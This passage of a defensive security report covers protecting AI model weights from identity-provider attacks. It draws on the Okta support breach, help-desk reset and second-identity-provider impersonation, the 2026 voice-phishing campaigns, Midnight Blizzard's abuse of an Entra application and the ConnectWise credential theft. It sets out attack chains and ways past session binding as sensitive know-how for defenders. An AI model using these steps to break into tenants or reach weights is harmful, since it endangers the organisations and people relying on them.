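The intruder copied 76 of the 120 repositories to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the copies had left its systems, so it treated them as stolen. The small fractions understate the harm, because the intruder chose carefully. The tickets covered subjects such as rotating secrets, bypassing multifactor authentication and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. Most of the 76 repositories dealt with backups, remote access, network configuration or how identity works at Cloudflare. This kind of material would give someone planning to steal model weights an excellent start.

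The intruder also created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and later installed Sliver, a tool for controlling a computer remotely. On November 23, the intruder added one of the stolen service accounts to an administrator group. An automated alert went off two minutes later, and Cloudflare disabled the service account 35 minutes after that.

To clean up after the intrusion, Cloudflare rotated more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and replaced the equipment in a Brazilian data center that the intruder had tried but failed to enter. A large part of its technical staff worked on this from late November until January 5. CrowdStrike, an outside security firm, investigated separately and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed, which makes Cloudflare's description of the attack the most thoroughly checked of any victim's.

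The AWS environment is good evidence that separating cloud accounts works, but only against the type of credential the intruder held. That credential gave access to one environment, and Okta had refused the intruder's attempt to log in there. An intruder with an administrator's live Okta session could have bypassed the separation by using Okta to sign in to each account that trusted it.

### Binding a session to a network or a device

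Session binding makes a copied cookie less useful by tying it to the network its owner signed in from. Okta offers two versions for administrators. The looser one ends the session if requests start coming from a different autonomous system number (ASN), which identifies the network operator. The stricter one ends it if the IP address changes. Either would probably have stopped the intruder at 1Password, who worked from a rented server at the hosting company LeaseWeb, whereas the employee had been on hotel Wi-Fi.

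Attackers can get past both checks. An attacker who rents a server from the victim's network operator can pass the ASN check. The IP check is harder to pass, but everyone in an office or on a company VPN may share one public address, and malware on the administrator's laptop sends requests from the correct address. The checks can also sign out legitimate administrators. A VPN combined with a filtering proxy can make a laptop appear to switch networks, and Okta advises affected customers to let traffic to Okta bypass the proxy. Okta's *General Security* also describes a zone of exempt IP addresses. An administrator frustrated by sign-outs could make this zone so wide that the binding gives little protection, so the company should review it regularly.

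Binding the session to a physical device is stronger. With Okta's *Device-Bound Single Sign-On*, the laptop holds a key in its security chip, and Okta ties the session to that key. A HAR file would not contain the key, so someone who stole the file could not use the session on another machine. The feature requires a laptop that the company has joined to Okta. The session lasts until the user signs out of the laptop or an administrator ends it, even if the laptop is locked. This is convenient, but it gives malware on the laptop more time to use the session.

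Browsers are gaining similar protection. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced it for Chrome on Windows in April 2026 in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*. Google Workspace turned it on by default for its users in May (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Elsewhere, each website has to adopt the feature. Chrome's *Intent to Ship* claims only a limited benefit, which is that malware has to act on the victim's own device, where it is easier to detect. The feature also doesn't yet cover the whole path from an identity provider to a cloud account. AppSec Adventures' *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) lists binding across single sign-on as a future improvement.

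### Covering the API as well as the console

BeyondTrust's experience suggests that a company should test every restriction on its Okta administrators both in the console and through the API, using the same session cookie. If an action blocked in the console works through the API, the company should tighten its global session policy first.

Okta can also require administrators to prove their identity again before making certain changes, which it calls protected actions. Okta's *Protected actions in the Admin Console* lists these, including changing an external identity provider, assigning an administrator role and creating an API token. This prompt would have been a serious obstacle at 1Password, because the intruder had a cookie but no security key.

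The list omits several actions that an intruder could use to reach model weights. It covers resetting a super administrator's authenticators, but not resetting an ordinary engineer's, creating a user, or adding a user to an ordinary group. An intruder with a stolen administrator session could therefore create an account like "svc_network_backup" and add it to the group that has access to the weights without triggering a prompt. The company has to cover these actions with alerts, or remove the group as described earlier and assign people directly.

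Alerts should flag inconsistent activity. BeyondTrust recommends searching for administrative activity through the API without a matching console login, sessions without a sign-in event, and administrators who were denied access to the console and did not get in within an hour. These rules will produce some false alarms, but an organization with five super administrators can check each one.

API tokens need separate treatment because they work without a browser session. Winterford's *Protecting Administrative Sessions in Okta* recommends accepting each token only from known IP addresses, keeping a list of what each is for, and replacing them regularly.

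### Cleaning support files and rotating everything

After the breach, Okta advised customers to remove all credentials, cookies and session tokens from a HAR file before sharing it, SecurityWeek reported. This is worth doing, but it relies on someone recognizing every secret in a long and messy file. To reduce that reliance, the administrator can end the session as soon as the recording is finished, so that any cookie left in the file no longer works. If an account with few permissions can reproduce the fault, the administrator should use that account instead.

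Copies of these HAR files also accumulate inside the company. Cloudflare had to delete all the ones that staff had uploaded to its wiki. The password that led to the breach had leaked in a similarly mundane way, and Okta responded by blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. A developer should do the same on any machine used to administer the weight environment.

Rotating credentials is harder because it has to be complete. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials and still suffered a second intrusion through the four it missed. It had left those four in place because it thought they were unused, which was a reason to delete them. If nobody uses a credential, deleting it does no harm, and if something breaks, the company learns that the credential was in use. After rotation, the company should try each old credential to confirm that it fails. Rotation only covers credentials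 that the company knows about, so it wouldn't have removed the user that the intruder created in Cloudflare's Atlassian software.

### What Okta enforces by default in 2026

Okta has made administrators' sessions much safer since the breach. According to Okta (2025), it has tied administrators' requests to the IP address of their sign-in by default since August 2024, including requests to the API. Other protections still depend on what each customer sets up:

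| Protection | State in 2026 | What the customer should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP binding for administrators | On by default | Whether it is still on, and which addresses are exempt |
| Limits on Admin Console sessions | By default, 12 hours in total and 15 minutes idle | Whether anyone has lengthened them |
| Multifactor authentication for the Admin Console | Required in every new policy | Whether older policies require it too |
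| Protected actions | Gradual rollout to customers from 2025 | Whether the feature is active, and for which actions |
| Device-Bound Single Sign-On | Generally available since May 2026, but customers have to set it up | Whether every administrator's laptop is joined to Okta |

Shorter sessions would have made little difference at BeyondTrust, where the intruder needed at most half an hour. Okta has also begun to block requests that match signs of known attacks, such as a suspicious IP address, unless a customer opts out. In its October release, Okta (2026) added log entries for these blocks to customers' test orgs. The blocking should help customers targeted later in an attack more than those targeted first, because in 2023 Okta learned the crucial IP address from a customer the intruder had already attacked.

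Since January 2026, Okta has slightly relaxed these protections by reusing an administrator's active session when he or she opens the Admin Console, to cut down on repeated authentication prompts. BeyondTrust and Winterford both recommend prompting for authentication at every sign-in, because a person with a stolen cookie can't complete the prompt. A company that relies on this prompt can check whether it still appears by opening the console from a signed-in session.

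The bigger gap is in protecting people who aren't administrators. An engineer who is approved to read the weights is usually an ordinary user in Okta, so the default IP binding doesn't apply to her. According to Okta, an ordinary session stays valid when the user's IP address changes, unless the customer has set Okta to check again. Someone who copies her cookie may therefore be able to open the AWS console as her from anywhere. The company can prevent this by requiring her security key every time she signs in to AWS, even if she already has an Okta session. This takes the eight approved people a few seconds a day. It does not protect an AWS session she has already opened.

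## Protecting the provider's administrators and help desk

Requiring a security key at every sign-in protects the weight accounts only as long as the enrolled key belongs to the right person. A caller who persuades the help desk to reset an administrator's authenticators can enrol their own device and use it to pass later checks. The intruder then uses the customer's own tenant as an administrator would, so the attack needs no flaw in Okta or Entra ID and no break-in at the vendor.

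### From one reset to a second identity provider

Okta warned customers about such attacks at the end of August 2023, a month before someone began stealing session cookies from its support files. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes a pattern that several US customers had reported:

1. The intruder already had a super administrator's password, or could tamper with the Active Directory system that checked passwords on Okta's behalf.
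2. The intruder phoned the help desk and asked for a reset of all the administrator's authenticators.
3. The intruder signed in as the administrator from an unfamiliar device, through a proxy service that hid their location.
4. From there, the intruder gave other accounts more power or reset other administrators' authenticators, and in some cases removed the requirement for a second proof of identity.
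5. The intruder connected a second identity provider, which they controlled, to the customer's Okta org.
6. In that second provider, the intruder changed a username to match a real employee's, then opened the employee's applications through Okta.

Step 5 relies on inbound federation, the legitimate feature that the intruder at 1Password tried to exploit. Companies use it after mergers, for example, because it saves months of work. Super administrators, organization administrators and anyone with a custom role that includes the permission can add a provider.

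*Okta cross-tenant impersonation* (Matthews, 2023) says the technique became widely known after attackers used it to deploy ransomware against the casino company MGM. In *Behind the Breach*, Wang and Wisniewski (2023) report several more cases from their own investigations and warn that the technique lets an attacker impersonate any legitimate user.

### Why an added provider defeats account separation

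In the earlier example, eight approved people could sign in to three weight accounts through Okta. Phishing one of them would give an intruder only that person's access, but an intruder who adds an identity provider can sign in as any of the eight, or as anyone who uses the company's other 37 accounts, without needing their passwords or laptops.

Okta accepts the statement from the intruder's provider, opens a session in the engineer's name, and signs a genuine assertion for AWS, so the weight accounts cannot detect the impersonation.

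Requiring the engineer's own security key for AWS might still stop the impersonator, but a super administrator can loosen that rule or reset the key. The protections Okta added after the support-system breach also help less here. IP binding detects a session that moves to another address, but this intruder starts a new session. Protected actions would require the intruder to authenticate before adding a provider, which they can do with the authenticator they just enrolled.

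Even if the company discovers the false reset and returns the account to its owner, the intruder can still get in through the added second provider until someone removes it.

### The 2026 phone-phishing campaigns

In much of the phone phishing in 2026, attackers pose as the help desk and call employees, rather than calling the help desk themselves. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes phishing kits that criminals offer as a service for these calls. The employee opens a copy of the company's sign-in page, and the caller controls what it shows while they talk. If the real site requires a code or an approval on the employee's phone, the caller can make the fake page request the same thing. Okta found such kits aimed at users of Google, Microsoft and its own service.

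In January, Silent Push's *Special Alert* reported that an alliance of the criminal groups Scattered Spider, LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters was targeting more than 100 organizations. The number of confirmed victims is much smaller. According to ZeroFox's *Possible ShinyHunter SSO Phishing Campaign Identified* (2026), the business-data company Crunchbase reportedly confirmed a breach. The investment service Betterment and the music site SoundCloud acknowledged incidents, but that doesn't establish that phone calls caused them.

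Google's security consultancy, Mandiant, found that these break-ins did not result from flaws in the vendors' products, according to Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026). The intruders' access depended on the permissions of the one employee whose session they had taken. That access was narrower than the 2023 technique allowed, but it is enough if the employee can read model weights. Obsidian Security's *behind the breach shinyhunters 2026 voice phishing campaign* reports that the intruders consistently took over an Okta account, changed its authenticators to keep their access, and then stole data from the connected applications.

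In November, Okta published a report on a crew it has tracked since March and calls O-UNC-053. From March to September, the crew's victims appeared on the ShinyHunters leak site one to 28 days after the crew registered phishing domains for them, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026). The site went offline after two arrests in September. On November 16, a new site called Inception began listing companies the crew had registered domains for. Okta thinks the crew very likely rebranded, but can't tell whether the crew runs the new site or works with another gang.

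Inception claimed seven victims within days, including the chipmaker AMD and PepsiCo. None of them had publicly confirmed an intrusion when Infobae's *Un grupo de extorsión llama por teléfono a empleados* (2026) appeared, and Okta could not verify the published data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* reported that the security company ReversingLabs confirmed the phishing kit on 21 domains and attributed 41 more to the operation with high confidence. The domains imitate dozens of brands, and TecnoAndroid's *Inception, la gang del vishing che punta alle credenziali SSO* names the AI developer Anthropic among them. A lookalike domain doesn't show that anyone called or breached the company it imitates.

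Arrests are unlikely to end these campaigns because the tools are easy to obtain. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes a control panel built to be sold to many operators, who can use it to launch a new campaign in minutes. Watching for lookalike domains gives little warning, since the November crew often registered a domain less than a day before using it, according to *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (The Hacker News, 2026).

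### Passkeys and hardware keys

A passkey or hardware security key works only with the site where its owner enrolled it, so it can't sign someone in through a lookalike page, however convincing the caller is. The Hacker News reported that the kit the November crew used was not designed to get past one. Okta has an interest in recommending this kind of protection because it sells a version, FastPass, but NetNewsLedger's *Canadian cyber agency warns of active help desk voice phishing campaign* (2026) reported that the Canadian government's cyber security agency gives much the same advice.

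Giving everyone a hardware key is not enough, because callers try to talk people out of using it. Since August 2026, Okta has seen a phishing kit used to tell employees that their YubiKey, a common brand of key, "may need to be re-registered", so that they type in a one-time code instead, according to Okta's *Threat Intelligence* (2026). This works only if the employee still has a weaker method enrolled and the sign-in policy allows it, according to Okta's *Threat actors*. The company should therefore remove codes and push approvals from the accounts of its administrators and the eight approved engineers, and require a phishing-resistant method in every policy that applies to them.

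It should then try to sign in without a key, because administrators don't always know what their own policies allow. When Okta made multifactor authentication mandatory for its Admin Console, it found that some administrators didn't know their rules let them in with a single factor, and that others had automated test accounts that needed to log in (*making mfa mandatory for securing the admin console front door*, 2025). An intruder could also use an exception made for a test account.

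Keys also don't protect a laptop that someone else already controls. In the third quarter of 2026, callers posing as IT staff persuaded employees to open remote-access sessions, in at least one case through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. Cisco's incident responders found that the callers seemed to know little beyond names and email addresses and would target any susceptible employee, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026). If the employee was an approved engineer with an open AWS session, the caller could use that session without signing in. Laptops used to reach the weights should block every remote-help tool except the one used by the company's own help desk.

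### When attackers turn to enrolment and recovery

Stronger sign-in pushes attackers towards the procedures for adding or replacing authenticators. Until 2025, the most common social engineering that Okta saw was attackers posing as support staff to collect passwords and codes. More recently, one in five of the warnings Okta sent to customers in one month concerned phishing domains with "passkey" in the name. In the campaign that prompted the Canadian alert, callers told employees they urgently had to switch to a passkey or enrol in multifactor authentication.

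Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes attackers who call employees and probably trick them into approving the registration of the attackers' own passkey in Entra ID. A policy that requires a passkey would then let the attackers in, because they would be signing in with a registered one.

Going back to codes would make sign-in easier to attack. Enrolment is easier to guard than sign-in because it is rare. An engineer may sign in several times a day but enrol a new key only once every few years, so the company can use a procedure that would be too slow for every login. Okta lets customers restrict who can add or change authenticators based on their network, device and existing authenticators. If adding a key requires an existing key and a company laptop, a caller who has obtained only a password and a code can't enrol one.

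This rule can't help someone who is getting a first key or has lost every key. A person has to decide those cases, usually at the help desk.

### Verifying people before a reset

The help desk should not accept personal details as proof of identity, because callers can find names, job titles and managers online. After the 2023 attacks, Okta recommended visual verification. A video call stops an attacker who can only imitate a colleague on the phone, but may not stop one who can fake the colleague's face. TechRadar's *Rethinking identity architecture to close the help desk security gap*, an opinion article by a product architect at the identity company Ping Identity, warns about deepfake video and cloned voices, which could also defeat a call back to the employee's manager. Ping Identity sells an alternative, but the warning is plausible enough that a video call should not be the only check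 before resetting access to model weights.

Meeting in person is much harder to fake, and the example company would need in-person resets for only 13 people, its eight approved engineers and five super administrators. If each of them enrols two keys and locks one away, losing a key won't normally require a reset, and the company has to buy only 26 keys. Someone who loses both while travelling will have to wait. An in-person check does not stop an employee from deliberately carrying out a false reset, so a second person should have to approve each reset.

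These protections don't help if the help desk can still reset these people's authenticators over the phone. The company has already removed its eight engineers from the groups that help-desk roles can manage. It should also remove its super administrators, since Okta advises customers to exclude highly privileged administrators from those groups. Help-desk workers would then be unable to reset the engineers' or super administrators' authenticators, even if a caller persuaded them to try.

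Okta recommends that self-service recovery start with the person's strongest authenticator and work only from trusted networks. AI agents now probe recovery pages as well as sign-in pages, and Okta has seen some attacks run for more than 390 hours. Some companies also automate identity tasks with Okta Workflows, where an administrator can set a flow (an automated procedure) to run for anyone who has its web address. If such a flow resets authenticators, an attacker with the address can use it instead of phoning the help desk, so the company should require the program calling the flow to authenticate.

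### Fewer administrators, with rights that expire

Okta also recommends that nobody hold powerful administrative rights permanently. Administrators would do their daily work with narrow roles and request more powerful ones for a limited time, and two people would have to approve each request. An intruder who took over an administrator's account could then do little with it, and would have to request the right to add an identity provider.

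Approvers can be fooled too, especially by a request from a colleague's real account. They should confirm requests through another channel, such as a phone number they already know. An intruder who controls the account can also wait until its owner has a legitimate request approved. The time limit applies only to the role, so an identity provider that the intruder adds during the approved hour keeps working afterward.

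The limits also have to cover organization administrators and anyone with a suitable custom role, since they can add providers as well.

### Alerts on new identity providers

Most companies rarely add an identity provider, so an alert for it should produce few false alarms. Okta's advisory gives customers the log events to search for, including these:

| Event in Okta's log | What happened | How to respond |
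| --- | --- | --- |
| `user.mfa.factor.reset_all` | Someone reset all of a user's authenticators | Ask the user in person or on a known number |
| `system.idp.lifecycle.create` | Someone added an identity provider | Disable it unless there is an approved request |
| Any event starting with `system.idp.lifecycle` | Someone added or changed an identity provider | Compare the change with the approved request |
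| `user.authentication.auth_via_IDP` | Someone signed in through an outside provider | Treat it as an attack if the company doesn't use inbound federation |

The company should use the broader search for `system.idp.lifecycle`, because an alert only for new providers could have missed the change at 1Password, where the intruder modified an existing connection to Google.

The alert should also reach someone through a system that doesn't use the same Okta tenant for sign-in. An intruder with super administrator access might be able to open the security team's mailbox or chat through Okta, and Mandiant found that intruders had deleted the email telling an employee about a newly enrolled authenticator, according to Decipher. The person who receives the alert needs the authority to disable a provider immediately, because the intruder may have an AWS session open within minutes, and disabling the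 provider won't end that session.

Alerts on additions and changes also won't reveal misuse of an identity provider that the company connected legitimately, such as one belonging to a business it bought. An administrator of that provider could produce a valid assertion naming one of the company's own privileged users. In November 2026, Okta advised customers to stop automatically linking such assertions to accounts with administrative permissions. The company should turn off automatic linking for its eight approved engineers, or that provider's administrators could sign in as one of them.

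## Finding trust between tenants: Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

A company can keep its weight accounts out of reach of the shared help desk and administrators by giving them their own tenant, with separate users, groups and sign-in policies. But this separation fails if an application from another tenant has powerful permissions in the new one. In late 2023, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service used such an application to get from an old Microsoft test tenant into Microsoft's corporate email.

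### One application in two tenants

Entra ID keeps two kinds of record for an application. The app registration is the master record, kept in the tenant where somebody created the application. It holds the application's credentials, usually a secret (in effect a password) or a certificate. The service principal is the application's identity in a particular tenant and holds its permissions there. A multi-tenant application has one registration and a service principal in every tenant that uses it.

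A tenant usually acquires the service principal when somebody there consents to the application's request for access. The application can request two types of permission. Delegated permissions let it act for a signed-in user, within the limits of that user's own access. Application permissions let it act without a signed-in user and often cover the whole tenant, so an administrator has to approve them.

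To enter a tenant, the application sends Microsoft its own ID, its credential and the tenant's ID. Wiz, a cloud security company, reconstructs such a request in *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*. Microsoft returns an access token that carries whatever permissions the application has in that tenant. Robbins (2024) points out in *Microsoft Breach* that a credential stored in somebody else's tenant can therefore be used to sign in to yours.

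So anyone who can add a credential to the registration can act as the application in the other tenant, without an account there. Robbins, a researcher at SpecterOps, lists five Entra roles that can add credentials to any application registered in their tenant, including Application Administrator and Hybrid Identity Administrator. The owner of a registration can also add credentials to it.

### From a test account to corporate mailboxes

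The intrusion at Microsoft began in late November 2023, according to the company's stock market filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). Microsoft's security team detected it on January 12, 2024, and attributed it to the Russian group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft describes these steps:

1. The intruder found the password of an account in an old test tenant by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The account had no multifactor authentication. The intruder tried only a limited number of accounts, a few times each, and routed the attempts through home internet connections to avoid attention.
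2. From that account, the intruder took over an old test application that had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. The intruder created more applications.
4. The intruder created a new user in the corporate environment, who consented to these applications.
5. Using the old test application, the intruder gave the new applications a role called full_access_as_app in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. This role allows access to mailboxes.
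6. The intruder signed in to Exchange Online as the new applications and collected employees' email.

The test tenant had its own users and passwords, so the password from step 1 would not have worked in the corporate tenant. The intruder got into the corporate tenant only because somebody had earlier given a test application permissions there. Microsoft did not explain why the application had these permissions or why nobody had removed them.

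### Why user sign-in rules did not apply

Microsoft says that if the same team set up the test tenant today, company policy would require multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped the password spray, but it would not have kept a dishonest employee with access to the test tenant, or an intruder with a copied session cookie, from taking over the same application.

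Stricter sign-in rules for employees in the corporate tenant would not have stopped the application either. The rules described so far, such as requiring a security key or a company laptop, apply when a person signs in. An application uses its own credential, so there is no user or device to check and nobody to prompt for a second proof. Justin Kohler of SpecterOps explained this in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* when attackers used a similar method in 2026.

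Step 4 did involve a user, but the intruder had just created that user. If the corporate tenant required a second proof, the intruder could presumably enrol one for them.

Resetting the test account's password after step 2 would not have ended the intrusion. Microsoft warns that attackers can use applications to keep access after they lose the account they started with.

### Which permissions the application held

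Microsoft has not published the exact permissions behind the "elevated access". SpecterOps and Wiz each tried to work them out from Microsoft's description, and both concluded that the test application had a service principal in the corporate tenant. They disagree on some of the rest:

| Question | Microsoft stated | Robbins inferred | Wiz inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What could the test application do in the corporate tenant? | It had "elevated access" | Most likely, grant any application permission | It might have had four permissions, including that one |
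| What power did the new user have? | Enough to consent to the new applications | Possibly none beyond an ordinary user's | Global Administrator |
| Where did the intruder register the new applications? | Not stated | In the test tenant or one of the intruder's own | In the test tenant, as an assumption |

The permission they agree on is AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All in Microsoft Graph. It lets an application grant any application permission to itself or any other application, without going through consent. Robbins works backwards from step 5. For one application to give another full_access_as_app, it needs either this permission or one of three powerful Entra roles, such as Global Administrator.

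Wiz adds permissions for creating users, creating applications and assigning administrator roles. It reasons that full_access_as_app requires an administrator's consent, so the new user must have been an administrator. But Microsoft wrote that the test application granted the role, so that step didn't need an administrator. Only Microsoft can confirm which version is right, but Robbins' needs fewer assumptions, because an application with AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All can give itself the other permissions on Wiz's list.

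Either version would have let the intruder take full control of the corporate tenant, for example by making a user Global Administrator. A Global Administrator can take over every Azure subscription attached to the tenant, so if the tenant held weights, this role would be enough to reach them.

### What the intruder reached

Microsoft has documented less than that. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that the group got into a small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. In March 2024, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the emails to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems.

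Some of the emails contained secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other, so the theft also endangered other organizations. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued Emergency Directive 24-02 to federal agencies on April 2 and published it on April 11. The directive required the agencies to analyze the stolen correspondence, reset compromised credentials and secure privileged Azure accounts.

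Microsoft has not published anything that describes a takeover of Entra ID itself, although the case is sometimes cited as a compromise of the company's identity service. In its March update, quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2024), Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a compromise of the customer-facing systems it hosts. In the steps described, the attackers also used real credentials and permissions, not forged tokens.

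Access to email alone could still threaten model weights. An application that can open every mailbox can read the password-recovery messages for an AWS root user. It can also search for credentials that engineers have emailed each other. A company with weights in a separate tenant should keep its recovery mailboxes out of the corporate email system, or treat every application with access to that system as part of the identity plane.

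### Suppliers' applications in 2026

Microsoft owned both tenants, but the application can also belong to a supplier. In March 2025, Microsoft reported that Silk Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had added its own passwords to an application that a victim had already approved, then used the application to collect email. The group had also compromised multi-tenant applications, which might have let it move between tenants.

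A larger case followed in October 2026. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, outside firms that run other companies' technology. Its Cloud Backup application copies clients' email and files, so an administrator at each client grants it broad permissions. Attackers obtained the application's credential, which worked in every tenant that had approved the application, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Huntress, a security company, confirmed unauthorized access to at least 162 tenants.

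Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group used AI agents to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations, but all of the more than 151,000 attempts failed. Using four stolen application credentials, however, it signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Defences against password guessing don't protect a tenant from an application it has already approved.

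In one tenant, a ConnectWise application gave itself the Global Administrator role. Within about five minutes it added credentials to two other applications there, including Huntress's own security product. The new credentials were valid until 2028 and would have kept working after ConnectWise shut its applications down. Elsewhere the harm is less clear. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports Microsoft's caution that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone took data. Huntress noted, however, that Microsoft doesn't log every kind of data an application reads, so a clean log doesn't rule out theft.

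The attackers also tried to access 16 organizations in fields such as national security and critical minerals, most of which didn't use ConnectWise's products. Help Net Security quotes Huntress's explanation that sign-ins failed wherever the application wasn't present, so the stolen credential that opened one tenant didn't work in others that had never approved the application. This is the best available evidence for removing applications that nobody needs.

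In November came another campaign against service providers and their clients. According to Jones (2026), in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*, the security company Todyl believes that one person was working through a stockpile of application secrets stolen before November 1. Todyl's figures were:

| Stage | Count |
| --- | --- |
| App registrations targeted | 45, at about 18 organizations |
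| App registrations successfully used to sign in | At least 33 |
| Organizations entered | 27 |
| Tenants searched | 25 |
| Files downloaded | 81 |
| Mailbox items accessed | About 2,300 |

The intruder targeted the registrations of about 18 organizations but entered more than that, presumably because the providers' applications also worked in their clients' tenants. The victims included clients in energy, government and transportation. The figures come from one security company, which said the attempts were continuing, so the totals may have risen. Todyl did not consider this a traditional supply chain attack. The intruder already had the secrets and signed in up to 24 times in ten seconds.

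An AI developer may not hire a managed service provider, but it probably uses suppliers for backup, security monitoring or identity management. Robbins names Okta among the companies whose applications legitimately use very powerful permissions in customers' Entra tenants. If a developer connects Okta to Entra, some people at Okta may therefore be able to reach its Entra tenant.

### Listing every outside application and administrator

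The audit should start in the tenant that protects the weights, because that's where outside applications have their service principals. The company should list:

1. Every application from another tenant. Each service principal has a field called `appOwnerOrganizationId`, which gives the tenant that owns the application. If it differs from the company's own tenant ID, the application is foreign. In 2024, the Azure portal did not display this field, and Robbins retrieved it through the browser's developer tools and with BARK, a free set of scripts. A blank field can mean a managed identity, which Azure runs for the customer's own resources.
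2. What each application can do. This includes its Graph permissions, its Entra roles and any Azure roles on the weight subscriptions. A search of the first two can miss an application that is Owner of a subscription.
3. Who owns it. An employee should be able to say what the application is for and who at the supplier is responsible for it.
4. Where its credentials are, and who can read or add them.
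5. Every delegated administrator, meaning a person at another company, such as a reseller or service provider, who has administrative rights in the tenant. These people may not appear in a list of applications. Microsoft says that Midnight Blizzard has exploited service providers' access to reach their customers.

Robbins recommends looking first for AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All and RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, because either makes an application as powerful as a Global Administrator. This is a sensible order for protecting a whole tenant, but reaching the weights may take less power. Directory.ReadWrite.All can't give an application more permissions, and Robbins considers it weaker than it sounds, but it can create a user and add members to an ordinary group. If that group has access to the weights, the application can give a new user access without becoming an administrator, unless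 the company restricts how new users enrol an authenticator. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reports that ConnectWise's backup application had this permission in customers' tenants.

This also matters to a company that keeps its weights in AWS or Google Cloud but uses Entra ID for sign-in. The foreign application does not appear in the company's cloud accounts, so the audit has to cover the Entra tenant as well.

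Credentials are the hardest part to trace, because they can be in several places. A supplier keeps the main ones in its own registration, where the customer can't inspect them. An intruder can add others inside the customer's tenant, as happened to Huntress's product. *Persisting on Entra ID applications and User Managed Identities with Federated Credentials* explains that an application with no stored secret can instead trust an outside identity provider, which lets a GitHub build job, for example, sign in as the application. Someone who checks only for secrets and certificates would miss this arrangement, and anyone who can change the build job may be able to use the application's permissions.

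The audit can itself create a risk. To run BARK automatically, Robbins registers an application that can read the entire directory and creates a secret for it. An intruder who stole the secret couldn't use it to change anything, but could use it to find out which applications to attack. The company should delete the secret after each audit or store it inside the weight environment.

### A separate tenant with four outside applications

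Suppose the example company keeps its weights in Azure instead, in a tenant with eight approved engineers and three administrators. On paper, 11 people can sign in or let others in. The audit finds four outside applications:

| Application | Owner | Access in the weight tenant | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment tool | The company's corporate tenant | AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All | Replace it with a narrower one registered in the weight tenant |
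| Old migration test | The company's corporate tenant | Directory.ReadWrite.All | Remove it |
| Backup service | A supplier | Reading and writing all files, and Directory.ReadWrite.All | Remove it and make backups inside the weight environment |
| Security monitoring | A supplier | Reading sign-in logs | Keep it |

In the corporate tenant, 13 people can add credentials to the deployment tool and the migration test. If none of them is already on the list, the true total is at least 11 + 13 = 24, plus anyone who can reset those 13 people's passwords. The backup supplier adds an unknown number of its own staff. Removing the first three applications brings the total back to 11. The monitoring supplier can still see who signs in, but can't produce a login.

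If the replacement for the deployment tool is registered in the weight tenant but its secret is in a corporate build system, anyone who can read that system's secrets can still sign in as the tool. Both the secret and the job that uses it have to move into the weight environment.

### Removing applications and keeping new ones out

If nobody needs an application, the company should remove its permissions and disable its service principal, then delete the service principal once it's clear that nothing depends on it. It should do the same for dormant applications. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that ConnectWise told its partners to check even tenants with unused connections to its backup service.

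If the company suspects an intrusion, it should not delete the application straight away. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* reported that Huntress advised ConnectWise customers to disable the applications without deleting them, and that ConnectWise asked customers to preserve their sign-in and audit records. After an application is disabled, access tokens it has already received may work until they expire. Disabling it also doesn't remove users, roles or credentials that the intruder has created, so someone has to search for those separately.

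Users can add new applications to a tenant by consenting to them. Wiz wrote that, by default, users could approve any application that didn't need an administrator's review, and it recommends limiting them to applications from verified publishers. Administrators of a tenant that holds weights can turn off user consent altogether, because its 11 users will rarely need a new application. Two administrators should approve each exception.

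Alerts should cover new service principals, new credentials on existing ones, and any grant of a powerful permission or role to an application. Application sign-ins appear in a separate log from the default user sign-in log, so the team has to collect both. An unfamiliar address in the application log is a useful but unreliable warning. ConnectWise's attackers signed in from a hosting company that the backup service didn't normally use, but Midnight Blizzard used home internet addresses that changed so often that Microsoft considered searching for known addresses insufficient.

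Scripts can now sign in to dozens of tenants in a minute, so an alert may arrive after an intruder has already copied data. Removing an application the company can manage without is therefore better protection than relying on alerts. The company should repeat the audit whenever it adds a supplier, merges with another business or turns on a Microsoft feature that links tenants.

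## Planning for forged tokens and flaws inside the provider

In the attacks described so far, the identity provider issued genuine tokens to the wrong person or application. An attacker who steals the key that signs tokens can instead forge them, and one who finds a flaw in how a service checks tokens can use a token the service should have rejected. A company with few administrators, strict sign-in rules and no unnecessary applications is still exposed to both attacks.

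### What a signature on a token proves

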